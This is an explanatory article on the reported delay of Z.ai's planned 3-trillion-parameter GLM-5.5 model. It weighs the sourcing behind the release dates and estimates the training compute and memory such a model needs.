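# The delay of GLM-5.5, Z.ai's planned 3-trillion-parameter AI model

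## Z.ai and the models that came before GLM-5.5

GLM-5.5 is a large language model, a program that writes text and computer code. The Beijing company Z.ai had planned to release it in November 2026, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it had missed that date and might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later (published in Singapore by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The model would have roughly 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, making it about four times the size of the company's present flagship.

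### The company

Much of the writing about Z.ai uses its older name, Zhipu AI. The company's official English name was Knowledge Atlas Technology until the summer of 2026, when the board proposed changing it to Z.AI Co., Ltd. Caixin Global (2025) describes it as a start-up founded in 2019 and incubated by Tsinghua University in Beijing. Caproasia, a financial news site, names the founders as two Tsinghua professors, Tang Jie and Li Juanzi.

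Z.ai's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. The share sale raised about HK$4.35 billion. Linklaters (2026), the law firm that advised Z.ai on the sale, called it the world's first stock-market flotation of a large AI model developer. Z.ai had earmarked about 70% of the proceeds for research on general-purpose models between 2026 and 2028, according to Caixin Global. By May, according to Caproasia, the share price had risen more than twelvefold from the offer price, and the company's market value was about $90 billion.

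That value rests on expectations, because Z.ai spends far more than it earns. Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports half-year revenue of 954 million yuan, five times the year-earlier figure. Research and development cost 2.13 billion yuan, more than twice the revenue, and the loss was 2.07 billion yuan. This loss was 12% smaller than a year earlier, but the 2025 figure included about 429 million yuan of non-cash charges on financial instruments held by early investors. The adjusted loss, which excludes such items, grew by 12% to 1.96 billion yuan.

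In the first half of 2025, Z.ai earned most of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines. A year later, 86.5% of its revenue came from its online platform, where developers pay for each use of a model. Programming is the main use, and Z.ai's sales for it depend heavily on how its newest model compares with competitors' models.

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Z.ai on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that suppliers may not provide with American goods, software or technology without a licence. The department's notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists ten companies of the Zhipu group, all on the grounds that their AI research advances China's military modernisation. The licence requirement applies to every item subject to US export rules, including items re-exported from a third country, and officials review applications with a presumption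 of denial. In practice this closes the legal route to buying Nvidia's advanced AI chips. The listing limits what others may supply to Z.ai, but American programmers may still use Z.ai's models. Renting chips in data centres abroad is a separate matter, which the Commerce Department addressed in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

### How Z.ai built GLM-5

Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026 and has published a good deal about it, enough to explain most of the terms needed to understand the delay of GLM-5.5. The main account is *GLM-5* (GLM-5 Team, 2026), a technical report from Z.ai and Tsinghua University.

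GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters. Training adjusts these in small steps to improve the model's output. The training text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and for most of training the model's task is to predict the next token from the ones before it.

GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its parameters to process each token, unlike the older "dense" design, which uses all of them. It has 256 experts, which are blocks of parameters, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. The model uses about 40 billion parameters, some 5% of the total, on any one token, and these are called its active parameters.

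All 744 billion of GLM-5's parameters have to sit in the chips' memory, but the amount of arithmetic per token depends mostly on the 40 billion active ones. GLM-4.5, the 2025 model that GLM-5 improved on, had 355 billion parameters, of which 32 billion were active. Z.ai therefore doubled the size of its model while raising the active count by only a quarter. A figure such as "3 trillion parameters" gives a fair idea of how much memory a model needs, but a poor idea of how much computing it takes to run.

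The team first pre-trained the model on about 27 trillion tokens, giving priority to code and reasoning material early on. In a middle phase of roughly 1.5 trillion more tokens, they lengthened the context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once, to 200,000 tokens. These two stages produced the base model, which contains most of the finished model's knowledge of the world but makes a poor assistant because it only continues a text in a plausible way.

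To make GLM-5 useful, Z.ai began post-training with worked examples of conversation, reasoning and programming. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking procedure scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. This stage started with problems in mathematics, science and code, moved on to "agent" tasks in which the model has to take many steps by itself (such as repairing real software or searching for information), and ended with general conversation. Each round tends to damage skills from the round before, so Z.ai added a last step that used earlier versions of GLM-5 as teachers to restore those skills.

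A developer has to choose a model's size before pre-training begins, and changing it later means starting again, or nearly so. But the developer can redo post-training from the same base model as often as it likes.

### One base model, four flagships

Tang said at a results call on 31 August 2026 that Z.ai had finished the base model of the GLM-5 series, with about 745 billion parameters, in January. The company decided then to keep this base for more than half a year, and planned the later training of GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 in advance. Ke Yang (2026) covered the call in *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* for the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily*.

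GLM-5 first appeared under the pseudonym Pony Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, shortly before the Chinese New Year that began the year of the horse. LatePost's *智谱推出对标DeepSeek的轻量旗舰模型，由10万国产卡支持* recounts how the model proved to be Z.ai's. GLM-5 scored 50 on the Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests and is run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. It was the first open-weights model, meaning one whose parameters anyone may download, to reach that score.

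Z.ai next released GLM-5.1 and then, on 13 June, GLM-5.2, which made the company well known abroad. Its stock-exchange notice, *推出GLM-5.2* (Knowledge Atlas Technology, 2026), announced a context window of a million tokens and a licence that lets anyone use and modify the model. *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reported that GLM-5.2 was the first Chinese model to rank among the top three worldwide on a major benchmark. Matt Velloso, a former vice-president at Meta and Google DeepMind, used it all day and found it the first open model good enough for daily work. The timing may have helped, because the day before the release the American developer Anthropic had shelved its most advanced public model, Claude Fable 5, to comply with a US government directive that blocked foreign users.

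GLM-5.3, released on 14 August, is the clearest case of what post-training alone can do. It has the same architecture as GLM-5.2 and the same number of total and active parameters. Z.ai spent one month on a larger set of long tasks and more reinforcement learning, and reported that the share of programming jobs the model completed from start to finish rose by over 50%. In its *Interim Results Announcement*, Z.ai described this as close to a controlled experiment. That is a reasonable description of the training, but the measurement is weaker because Z.ai built the test itself. A developer that trains a model on long programming tasks should expect it to score well on the developer's own test of such tasks.

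The outside index from Artificial Analysis shows the same pattern, though. GLM-4.7, the last flagship on the older base model, scored 42. GLM-5, which had a new and much larger base, scored 50, a gain of eight points. By late August, GLM-5.3 had gained another ten points on the same base as GLM-5, reaching 60. The comparison is rough, because Artificial Analysis revises its index from time to time and GLM-5 also had improvements in post-training. Still, the scores suggest that Z.ai's continued work on the same base was worthwhile.

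Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash later in August. Despite its name, it is a separate model from GLM-5.3, with a new architecture and its own pre-training corpus of about 30 trillion tokens, including images and video. Z.ai gives its size as 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, while LatePost gives a total of 300 billion. It costs a tenth as much to use as GLM-5.3, and Z.ai serves it entirely on Chinese chips. Z.ai says it also built the model to test the new architecture at medium size before building something bigger.

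### The "only post-training" question

By the end of August, Z.ai had released four flagship models in seven months, and all of them were built on the base model from January. On the results call, an analyst said the market suspected that Z.ai could "only do post-training" and asked why the company had been so restrained about parameter count.

JPMorgan had read the same facts in the company's favour two weeks earlier. In a research note of 16 August, which Dong Jing summarised in *摩根大通：GLM-5.3升级+DeepSeek提价重塑中国AI，上调智谱与MiniMax目标价*, the bank argued that GLM-5.3 had shown that substantial gains were possible without another big pre-training run. If so, competition depends more on data quality, reinforcement learning and engineering, and Z.ai looked good at these. The bank raised its share price target from HK$1,600 to HK$1,800. It added that one release would not be enough, and that rivals such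 as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, would respond.

Tang replied to the analyst that Z.ai had chosen this path. He said that Chinese developers generally train on 30 to 50 trillion tokens, and that a larger base model brings limited gains with that much data. He added that the best size is debatable when computing power is also limited. Z.ai could still get more from the middle phase of training and from post-training, so he thought the parameter count did not matter for the time being.

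Tang's answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but Z.ai's choice was less free than he made it sound. A company with more chips would face a different trade-off and might well have chosen differently. His point about data is also hard to square with a 3-trillion-parameter model. If 30 to 50 trillion tokens are too few to justify a much larger base model, Z.ai needed either to find more data or to change its mind before building one.

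The charge was false if taken literally, because GLM-5.3-Flash was a new base model that Z.ai had trained that same year. But it had less than half the parameters of GLM-5, so it did not show whether the company could train a larger one.

Liu Debing, the chairman, said on the call that once Z.ai had pushed post-training to its limit, the next stage of growth would have to come from the base model. The *Interim Results Announcement* explains that post-training brings the quickest return but works on abilities the model already has from pre-training, so the base model limits what post-training can achieve. Z.ai held that GLM-5.3 was still some way below that limit. It also said it was already training the next base model, with a larger effective scale, a longer context window, and text and images in a single design. Tang added that the number of active parameters would stay under control, to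 keep the model fast and affordable. The company's description of the next base model included neither a parameter count nor a release date.

A larger base model would have addressed the analysts' points in a way that another round of post-training could not. In January, Z.ai had decided to keep its old base model for more than half a year. Ten months later, on November 23, it released GLM-5.4, which was again built on an existing 750-billion-parameter model.

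## What was reported, and how the release date moved

The news that GLM-5.5 was running late came from a single Reuters article, published on 26 November 2026, which cited two unnamed people. Nearly all later coverage of the delay repeats that article. Outsiders' knowledge of the delay therefore depends on what those two sources said and how it compares with the release dates that circulated earlier.

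### The Reuters article, claim by claim

Both people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and had yet to do so. In the version that The Business Times printed, they are "familiar with the matter" and spoke on condition of anonymity. That standard newsroom phrase can cover an employee, an investor, a supplier or an official, and the article doesn't specify which. Reuters published with four days of November left, so Z.ai could in principle still have kept to its plan, but the month ended without a release. The claim that Z.ai had planned a November release and had not yet made it is the safest in the article, since two people vouched for the plan and anyone can check whether the model has come out.

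The rest of the account comes from only one of the two people, who said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation, the practice of training a model on a more capable model's answers, had partly delayed GLM-5.5. Z.ai had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, this person said, but new US restrictions on computing power could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The figure of roughly 3 trillion parameters may well come from this person too, because it appears in the same sentence as the remark about distillation.

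The word "partly" implies that something else also delayed the model, but Reuters did not report what. "Could" makes the 2027 date a forecast, and the rule behind it had been in effect for only one week, too short a time for anyone to have seen its effect on a training schedule. Of the two American measures, the source said distillation safeguards had contributed to the delay so far, while the chip rule could cause a further one.

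If the chip rule threatened a plan to complete training by year-end, training was probably still unfinished in late November. That would not fit the harmless explanation that Z.ai had a finished model and was waiting for a convenient launch day.

Near the top of its article, Reuters presented these details as evidence for a broader conclusion, that OpenAI's and Anthropic's efforts against distillation "have slowed Chinese AI development". It had separate information about Moonshot, but for Z.ai the conclusion depends on one person who said "partly". Both of that person's explanations also put the fault outside Z.ai. Someone close to the company would rather blame American safeguards than a training run that went badly, and someone in Washington who favours the restrictions would be glad to report that they work. These possible motives are good reasons to want a second source, which Reuters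 did not have, though they don't show that the account is wrong.

Z.ai had not responded to Reuters' request for comment by the time of publication, and the lack of a response does not confirm the report.

### From "could" to "has"

Some journalists retold the story carefully. In *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, published by The Next Web on the same day, Constantin (2026) kept the number of sources for each claim and the word "could".

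*US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026), published a day later, on 27 November, on the Pakistani site Paktechstan, had a headline in which GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's next model "Slip Into 2027". The headline presented the delay as fact when almost five weeks of the year remained. The body of the article correctly explains that the restrictions could push the launch into 2027.

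Zazoom changed the story in a different way in its Italian summary, *Le restrizioni USA sui chip frenano l’AI cinese* (2026), which states that Z.ai "ha rinviato il lancio" ("has postponed the launch"). Reuters had reported a plan that Z.ai did not meet, but nobody had reported that Z.ai decided to postpone the launch. Zazoom also linked the postponement to US chip restrictions, whereas Reuters' source had linked the missed November date to distillation safeguards. Zazoom took its item from nerdpool.it, which cited Reuters through another site, The Outpost, so the qualifications could have been lost at several points.

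Such articles add no evidence, however many there are, because they repeat what the same two people said. Both reported the missed date, and one of them is the only source for everything else.

### Summer 2026: ambitions and forecasts

The earliest statement that people now treat as a target for GLM-5.5 came in June, shortly after the release of GLM-5.2. Elon Musk, replying to an online post about when China might produce a rival to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, guessed the first quarter of 2027. Tang Jie answered that it would not take that long. *Is China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5?*, Shen's article in the *South China Morning Post*, reported the reply as a prediction that a Chinese model could match Fable 5 before the end of 2026. Jowi Morales of Tom's Hardware, a technology news site, took Tang to mean that the model would come from Z.ai.

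If Tang was talking about Chinese models in general, another company could prove him right, and Moonshot arguably did so within weeks. It released Kimi K3 on 17 July. CNFOL's *里昂：Kimi K3带动中国大模型规模升级 重申智谱AI(02513)跑赢大市评级* (2026) reports that the broker CLSA put the model at the level of Fable 5 in programming, agent tasks and knowledge work. Under either reading, Tang had predicted a level of ability and had not promised a release date.

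Two days after Kimi K3 appeared, Z.ai's management held a conference call with analysts. According to a CLSA note carried by CNFOL, management said that GLM-5.3 would come in the near term as a small update, and that the next generation would have a new architecture and aim for a "Fable-level" experience in real-world use. GLM-5.3 came out 26 days later, but management apparently gave no date for the next generation.

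In July 2026, CLSA expected Kimi K3 to push more Chinese developers, including Z.ai, to release models with over 2 trillion parameters within twelve months. A launch in the first quarter of 2027 would be later than the reported November plan but still well within CLSA's forecast.

A much earlier date, August 2026, was also circulating. In *GLM 5.5 Release Date, Rumors, and API Availability*, a post on the website of the AI vendor EvoLink, Jacey (2026) traced it to a report by the Chinese broadcaster CGTN, which had cited Reuters and a forecast by JPMorgan. Jacey warned developers that Z.ai had neither announced the model nor set a date. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash instead. By about 20 August another vendor, CometAPI, was citing a Reuters description of GLM-5.5 as a later milestone on Z.ai's roadmap, with no commitment to a launch. There is no sign that Z.ai had ever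 planned to release GLM-5.5 in August, so the missed forecast should not be counted as the first slip in the schedule.

### What Z.ai said on the record

Z.ai made its fullest public statement about its next large model with its half-year results on 31 August, but gave no size or release date. IT Home's *智谱披露下一代大模型规划* (2026) adds two details from the results event that are relevant to the schedule.

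Post-training and the middle phase of training were still to come. For GLM-5.3, post-training alone had taken about a month, on a base model that Z.ai already knew well. A November release left less than three months for all the remaining stages on a new, larger model. That was possible, but it left little time to fix any problems.

Z.ai also wanted to be able to serve the new model at full commercial scale from the first day of its release. Even with training complete, it would have to wait until it had enough chips and software in place to answer its customers' requests. A delay in either training or this preparation could therefore move the release date of GLM-5.5.

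In Ke Yang's account of the results call, Tang also spoke about a future GLM-6.0, which he hoped would be able to judge for itself when to stop and when to correct its own work. The name GLM-5.5 does not appear in the account. One can reasonably infer that the "next base model" of August and the GLM-5.5 of the November reports are the same project, since both are larger successors to the GLM-5 base.

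Z.ai's release history was reason enough to expect a new flagship in the autumn. The *Interim Results Announcement* says that Z.ai went through six versions, from GLM-4.6 to GLM-5.3, in about eleven months, or roughly one every two months. GLM-5.3 appeared on 14 August, so at that pace the next version would have arrived in mid-October.

### The leaked October notes

A precise date then appeared in mid-October, in notes from what Chinese investors call an expert call. On such a call, investors question someone who is supposed to know a company or industry from the inside, and written notes often circulate afterwards. The expert may be a current or former employee, a supplier or a consultant.

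Kuai Keji's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026), a technology news item of 21 October, summarised the notes. According to them, Z.ai would release GLM-5.5 at the end of October or the beginning of November, and the model would have considerably more than the 1.6 trillion parameters rumoured earlier. Several cloud companies were already negotiating how to share the revenue. Z.ai had also recently solved some training problems, and the expert now expected the model to reach the level of Fable.

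Kuai Keji cautioned that nobody could fully confirm this information. It then argued that the claim about Fable was credible because Tang had told Musk much the same thing in June, and that remark became support for an October release. In *智谱从 7440 亿到 3 万亿*, a blog post on Eastmoney that same day, an investor was more sceptical, calling the notes "so-called" expert notes and admitting to not knowing whether they were real.

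The model's reported size is some evidence that the notes were genuine. They gave a range of 2.5 to 3.5 trillion parameters, and a month later both the Chinese business press and Reuters' source put the model at about 3 trillion. But the later figures may have come from the same source as the notes, or from the notes themselves, in which case the agreement is only weak evidence. The notes also mention large-scale service from the day of release, but Z.ai had announced that goal in August, so a forger could have copied it.

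The missed date also does not settle whether the notes came from a genuine insider, since an insider could accurately describe a plan that later failed. The notes' "the end of October or the beginning of November" is close to the November plan that two people described to Reuters. At most, the notes support the claim that a release around the start of November was already under discussion in October. The remark about training problems would be more interesting if anyone could verify it, because Reuters' source did not mention difficulty with the training itself.

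Z.ai itself mentioned a new model that week, in a notice to subscribers of its GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers. It offered some of them compensation for a period in which the model had seemed less capable, and promised another reset of their usage limits once the new model was out. JRJ's *智谱就GLM Coding Plan“降智”发补偿通知，预告新模型发布后再赠额度重置机会* (2026), a machine-written news item of 23 October, quotes the promise, which doesn't name the model or give a date. Z.ai's next model was GLM-5.4, so the notice may not have been about GLM-5.5. The same item cites a research note from the broker China Securities, which expected GLM-5.5 and several other Chinese models in the fourth quarter.

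### November: the date moves to December

There was no release in the first half of November. On 21 November, a month after its article on the leaked notes, Kuai Keji wrote in *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026) that it expected GLM-5.4 the following week and that GLM-5.5 would probably not arrive until December. It gave no source for the December date. The fairly gloomy article also says that Z.ai had gone almost a hundred days without a new model and that readers should not expect too much even from GLM-5.5.

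On 23 November, the day Z.ai released GLM-5.4, two reports cited its management's expectations for the next model. Lü Qian (2026), in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, wrote for the business news outlet Yicai that management expected to launch GLM-5.5 in December. *中国大模型周调用量连续30周第一！智谱GLM-5.4上线 3万亿参数GLM-5.5预计12月发布* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper, appeared on Eastmoney less than an hour later. It said that management expected to launch a flagship of about 3 trillion parameters in the fourth quarter, but attributed the December date for GLM-5.5 to general market expectations.

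The two versions are so alike that they may well come from the same briefing or broker's note. If so, one of the outlets changed it. Either Yicai attributed to management a month that only the market had named, or The Paper was vaguer than it needed to be. The difference in timing was small, since only 38 days of the fourth quarter were left. Still, it matters whether Z.ai's managers had named a month or only a quarter, and this is unclear. Neither outlet identified or quoted a manager. Both used a standard phrase in Chinese journalism that roughly means "it is understood that".

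The table lists the known targets by the date on which each one appeared.

| Date | Who set or reported the target | Kind of source | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Tang Jie to Elon Musk, in Shen | Founder in public | A Chinese match for Claude Fable 5 before the end of 2026; no release date |
| 19 July | Z.ai's management, in CLSA's note at CNFOL | Management through a broker | New-architecture model some time after GLM-5.3; no date |
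| 20 July | CLSA, at CNFOL | Broker's forecast | By July 2027 |
| By 27 July | JPMorgan, in Jacey | Bank's forecast at third hand | August 2026 |
| 31 August | Z.ai's executives, in Ke Yang | Company on the record | Next base model in training; no date |
| 21 October | Expert-call notes, in Kuai Keji | Unverified leak | End of October or beginning of November |
| 23 October | China Securities, in JRJ | Broker's forecast | Fourth quarter of 2026 |
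| 21 November | Kuai Keji | Press, no source given | December |
| 23 November | Lü at Yicai | Press citing management | December |
| 23 November | The Paper, at Eastmoney | Press citing management | Fourth quarter; the market expects December |
| 26 November | Two people, in The Business Times | Anonymous sources | November, not met |
| 26 November | One of the two, in The Business Times | Anonymous source | Year-end hoped for; first quarter of 2027 or later possible |

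Z.ai's executives know the schedule better than anyone, but they disclosed the least about it. They named no release date in August, and a listed company has good reason to avoid naming one it might miss. GLM-5.5 is therefore late only against a plan that Z.ai never announced, and the company has broken no known public promise about the model.

Of the sources that give a date, Reuters' are the most trustworthy. Reuters does not name them, but it knows who they are and could judge whether they were in a position to know. Nobody has vouched in this way for the unidentified expert in the leaked notes. The reports citing management are more trustworthy than the notes but less so than Reuters' sources. They come from established news organisations and cite people who should know the plans. But the organisations do not explain how they learned management's views, and their accounts of what management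 expected differ.

### November and year-end

Reuters' article gives two targets for the same model without explaining how they relate. One of the two people who described the November plan also spoke of year-end, so the two targets do not reflect a disagreement between sources, and this person saw no contradiction between them.

The simplest possibility is that one date replaced the other. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German article that relies on the news site heise, says that Z.ai had wanted to release the model in November but was now aiming for the end of the year. The Chinese reports fit this account well. In them, the expected date had already moved from around the start of November to December several days before Reuters published.

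Reuters, however, wrote that Z.ai "had hoped" to finish by year-end, which sounds like an older hope that the new US rule had put in doubt. That wording is a little odd if year-end was a new target set in late November. It makes more sense if November was a working date within a longer deadline. Many software teams plan to finish some weeks before their final deadline, and the "fourth quarter" that The Paper attributed to management would cover both dates. Tang's answer to Musk in June had also given Z.ai a reason to want the model out in 2026.

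The order of the reports suggests that Z.ai moved its target from November to December, but their wording suggests that the deadline was always the end of December, with some margin built in. The evidence is too thin to say which is right with any confidence, and the answer affects how serious the delay looks. If Z.ai moved the target, it has already rescheduled once and may have to do so again, whereas if the deadline was always the end of December, it has only used up its margin.

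On either reading, December was the working expectation in the last week of November. Yicai reported it four days after the US rule took effect, so management may have believed it could finish on time despite the rule. The expectation may also have predated the rule, and Yicai's information may have been out of date. Reuters' source was more pessimistic three days later but described March only as a possibility, so both reports may reflect the same schedule.

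### After 26 November

Coverage in the following days added no new facts about the release date. On 28 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026) still reported that GLM-5.5 "may not launch until 2027". As of 5 December, there was no known release, and no known statement from Z.ai confirming the delay, denying it or setting a new date.

Z.ai had not yet missed its year-end target. If it releases GLM-5.5 by 31 December, the model will be at most a month behind the November plan, a modest delay for a model of this size. A release at the end of March would be four months late. Reuters' source also said "or later", and nobody has given a latest date.

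## What a 3-trillion-parameter model requires

At about 3 trillion parameters, GLM-5.5 would probably take three to five times as much computing to train as GLM-5 did. Developers of models that large have also had to solve problems that hardly matter in smaller ones. Either difficulty could have made Z.ai miss its November date by one month, or even four, without any American measure.

### The size claims

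Z.ai has not published a parameter count for GLM-5.5. The first rumour was 1.6 trillion, which Kuai Keji corrected on 21 October because the leaked notes gave 2.5 to 3.5 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a rival Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, so the rumour may have started as a guess that Z.ai would match it.

By 21 November, Kuai Keji was reporting that the model would have more than 3 trillion parameters. Two days later, Lü reported about 3 trillion, four times the 745 billion of the existing base model, and Reuters' source gave roughly the same number on 26 November. That evening Kuai Keji published a lower range of 2 to 3 trillion, from a roadshow for investors. It also reported that a Z.ai executive, Yang Haoyi, had called the delay story false and that the model was still due in December. Z.ai had given Reuters no comment, so this second-hand denial is the closest thing to a company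 response.

The first parameter count was probably wrong. Z.ai is unlikely to have expanded its plan, because its next base model was already in training by 31 August, and going from 1.6 to 3 trillion parameters in October would have meant starting again a few weeks before the planned launch.

The 3 trillion figure is approximate. The ranges for GLM-5.5 run from 2 to 3.5 trillion parameters, or 2.7 to 4.7 times the present base. The closest comparison is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, according to its model card. GLM-5.5 would be about 7% larger than K3 at 3 trillion parameters, but smaller than K3 at the bottom of either range.

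Moonshot released K3 in July, which shows that a Chinese developer could train a model of this size in 2026. K3 is 2.7 times as large as its predecessor, Kimi K2, which had about a trillion parameters. Z.ai doubled the size of its models between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and would now have to quadruple it to reach 3 trillion parameters.

### The planned design and GLM-Omni

In its half-year results, Z.ai promised a longer context window and a single design for text and images. The current flagships lack this combined design, since GLM-5.3 handles only text. A developer can add an image-reading component to a finished language model, but a "natively" multimodal model trains on both text and images from an early stage, which gives it more to learn from but also more ways to fail.

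Tang had also promised to limit the number of active parameters. The leaked notes describe the architecture as fairly aggressive and designed to make both training and use fast. Nobody outside Z.ai knows whether GLM-5.5 shares the looped design of GLM-5.4.

In late October, some social media users thought they had found GLM-5.5 in a research paper from Tsinghua University and Z.ai, with Tang as corresponding author. The paper included experiments on GLM-Omni, an internal model that both reads and generates images. In *GLM-5.5 要来了？唐杰最新论文，曝出智谱神秘模型*, an article for the Chinese technology site Leiphone, Zheng Jiamei (2026) points out that the paper does not link GLM-Omni to any product version.

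In the paper, researchers tested whether a model can put into words what it has learned from pictures. They invented objects, such as a sports shirt named Arvenbrock with the number 10, and trained models to draw them from prompts that left the number out. GLM-Omni drew the right number on 72% of the shirts but gave the right number in text for only 2%. Across all seven kinds of facts, it was right in 54% of its pictures and about 15% of its written answers. Training it to draw the object before answering, in the same response, raised the written score to 27%.

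Z.ai's researchers were thus still working on a basic weakness of combined text-and-image models in the autumn of 2026. But the paper is poor evidence about GLM-5.5, because the team built GLM-Omni from GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a small vision model from 2025. GLM-Omni therefore cannot be an early version of a new 3-trillion-parameter base model.

### How much computing the training takes

A standard approximation gives the work of a training run as six operations for every active parameter and every token:

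FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, the model makes its prediction with about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter. Inactive parameters add almost no computation.

*GLM-5* reports that the GLM-5 base model has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens in total, which works out to 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Z.ai has published neither number for GLM-5.5, so the table uses three assumptions. It also assumes 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of the chip's theoretical maximum at the usual precision.

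| Model and assumption | Active parameters | Tokens | Training work | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5, published figures | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 20 days |
| GLM-5.5, low assumption | 40 billion | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 21 days |
| GLM-5.5, middle assumption | 80 billion | 40 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 56 days |
| GLM-5.5, high assumption | 120 billion | 50 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 104 days |

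The low assumption is possible but would be unusual. It would make only 1.3% of the model active on each token, compared with 5.4% for GLM-5 and 3.7% for Kimi K3. Figures in genaiassembling's newsletter article *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* imply a share of 3.1% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A 3-trillion-parameter model would have about 92 billion active parameters at DeepSeek's share and about 112 billion at Kimi K3's. It would have 161 billion at GLM-5's share, which is presumably the kind of number Tang wanted to avoid. The actual number is probably between the middle and high assumptions.

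The number of chips is just as uncertain, because nobody has reported how many Z.ai used. The table uses 10,000, a round figure for a large cluster and well above the 750-chip threshold in the US remote-access rule. Halving the number of chips would double every time in the table.

If Z.ai began pre-training in mid-August with 10,000 H100s or their equivalent, it would have had a base model around 10 October under the table's middle assumption, in time for a November release if post-training went well. Under the high assumption, it would have had one around 27 November and then needed at least another month before release. A somewhat larger model, a somewhat smaller cluster or a later start would be enough to make a November release infeasible.

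### What the estimate leaves out

All of these times are for a single run without mistakes. Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US House of Representatives made the same point about DeepSeek-V3's well-known training cost figure of $5.576 million. That figure covered only the final, successful pre-training run, at an assumed two dollars per chip-hour, and left out post-training and hundreds of earlier experiments.

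DeepSeek's cost figure also helps check the assumed speed. At two dollars per chip-hour, it implies about 2.8 million hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so each chip did about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. At that speed, training would take about 68 days under the middle assumption and 127 under the high one, a fifth longer than in the table.

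The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows quickly as the context window gets longer. Z.ai reduced this work in GLM-5 with a method from DeepSeek in which a small component, the indexer, picks out the earlier tokens that matter most. According to the paper *GLM-5*, the method cuts this part of the computation by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on long texts.

Post-training has become a large job. For Kimi K3, Moonshot trained nine specialised models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, then merged their skills into one model. The agents practised in isolated virtual computers, of which Moonshot created 51.2 million during training and testing, according to genaiassembling. Z.ai's reputation rests on post-training, so it is unlikely to have planned a small effort for GLM-5.5.

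### Memory

A 3-trillion-parameter model needs four times as much memory as GLM-5, no matter how few of its parameters are active. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up 3 terabytes. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 38 of them, compared with 10 for GLM-5.

Developers can reduce the memory needed by storing each parameter less precisely. Moonshot stores Kimi K3's parameters at about half a byte each, and at that precision GLM-5.5 would fit on 19 chips. But a working service also has to keep a record of every user's conversation in memory. It also has to spread the experts over many closely linked chips so that requests do not queue for the same chip. Moonshot's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends groups of at least 64 chips.

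This matters for the release date because Z.ai wanted to serve the new model at full scale from the first day. Moonshot and Z.ai had both already had trouble doing that with earlier models. Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3 came out because it was short of computing power. Z.ai postponed developers' access to GLM-5.3, which it had promised for 18 August, and angry customers telephoned its sales staff, according to 36Kr's *一个扭转命运的决定* (2026). GLM-5.3 is a quarter of the size planned for GLM-5.5.

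Training a model takes far more memory than running it. Besides the weights, the chips hold the latest correction to each parameter and a running record of past corrections. Together these often take 12 to 16 bytes per parameter. For 3 trillion parameters, that is 36 to 48 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 450 to 600 H100s before they process any text.

Z.ai was already short of chip memory when it trained GLM-5. Its team split the gradients, the corrections computed during training, among the chips so that each held only a share. It also moved intermediate results to the host computers' ordinary memory until the chips needed them again. The team reports that moving the results barely slowed training. But both measures rely on software that must work on thousands of chips at once, and a model four times as large leaves less slack.

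### Tang's argument against size

Tang argued against a bigger model on the August results call, less than three months before the planned release. He said that 30 to 50 trillion tokens were too few to justify one and that computing power was scarce.

The argument about data makes sense because the quality of a model's parameters depends on the text used to train them. GLM-5 was trained on 38 tokens per parameter. A 3-trillion-parameter model trained on 30 to 50 trillion tokens would have only 10 to 17. In a mixture-of-experts model, the data is spread thinner still because each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so the average expert processes less than 2% of the text, or about 0.7 trillion tokens if the corpus had 40 trillion.

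A developer with limited computing power has to choose between more active parameters and more training data. The computation required for training is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computing has to halve the data if it doubles the active parameters. The case for a moderately sized model is stronger if the company wants to reserve some of its computing for post-training.

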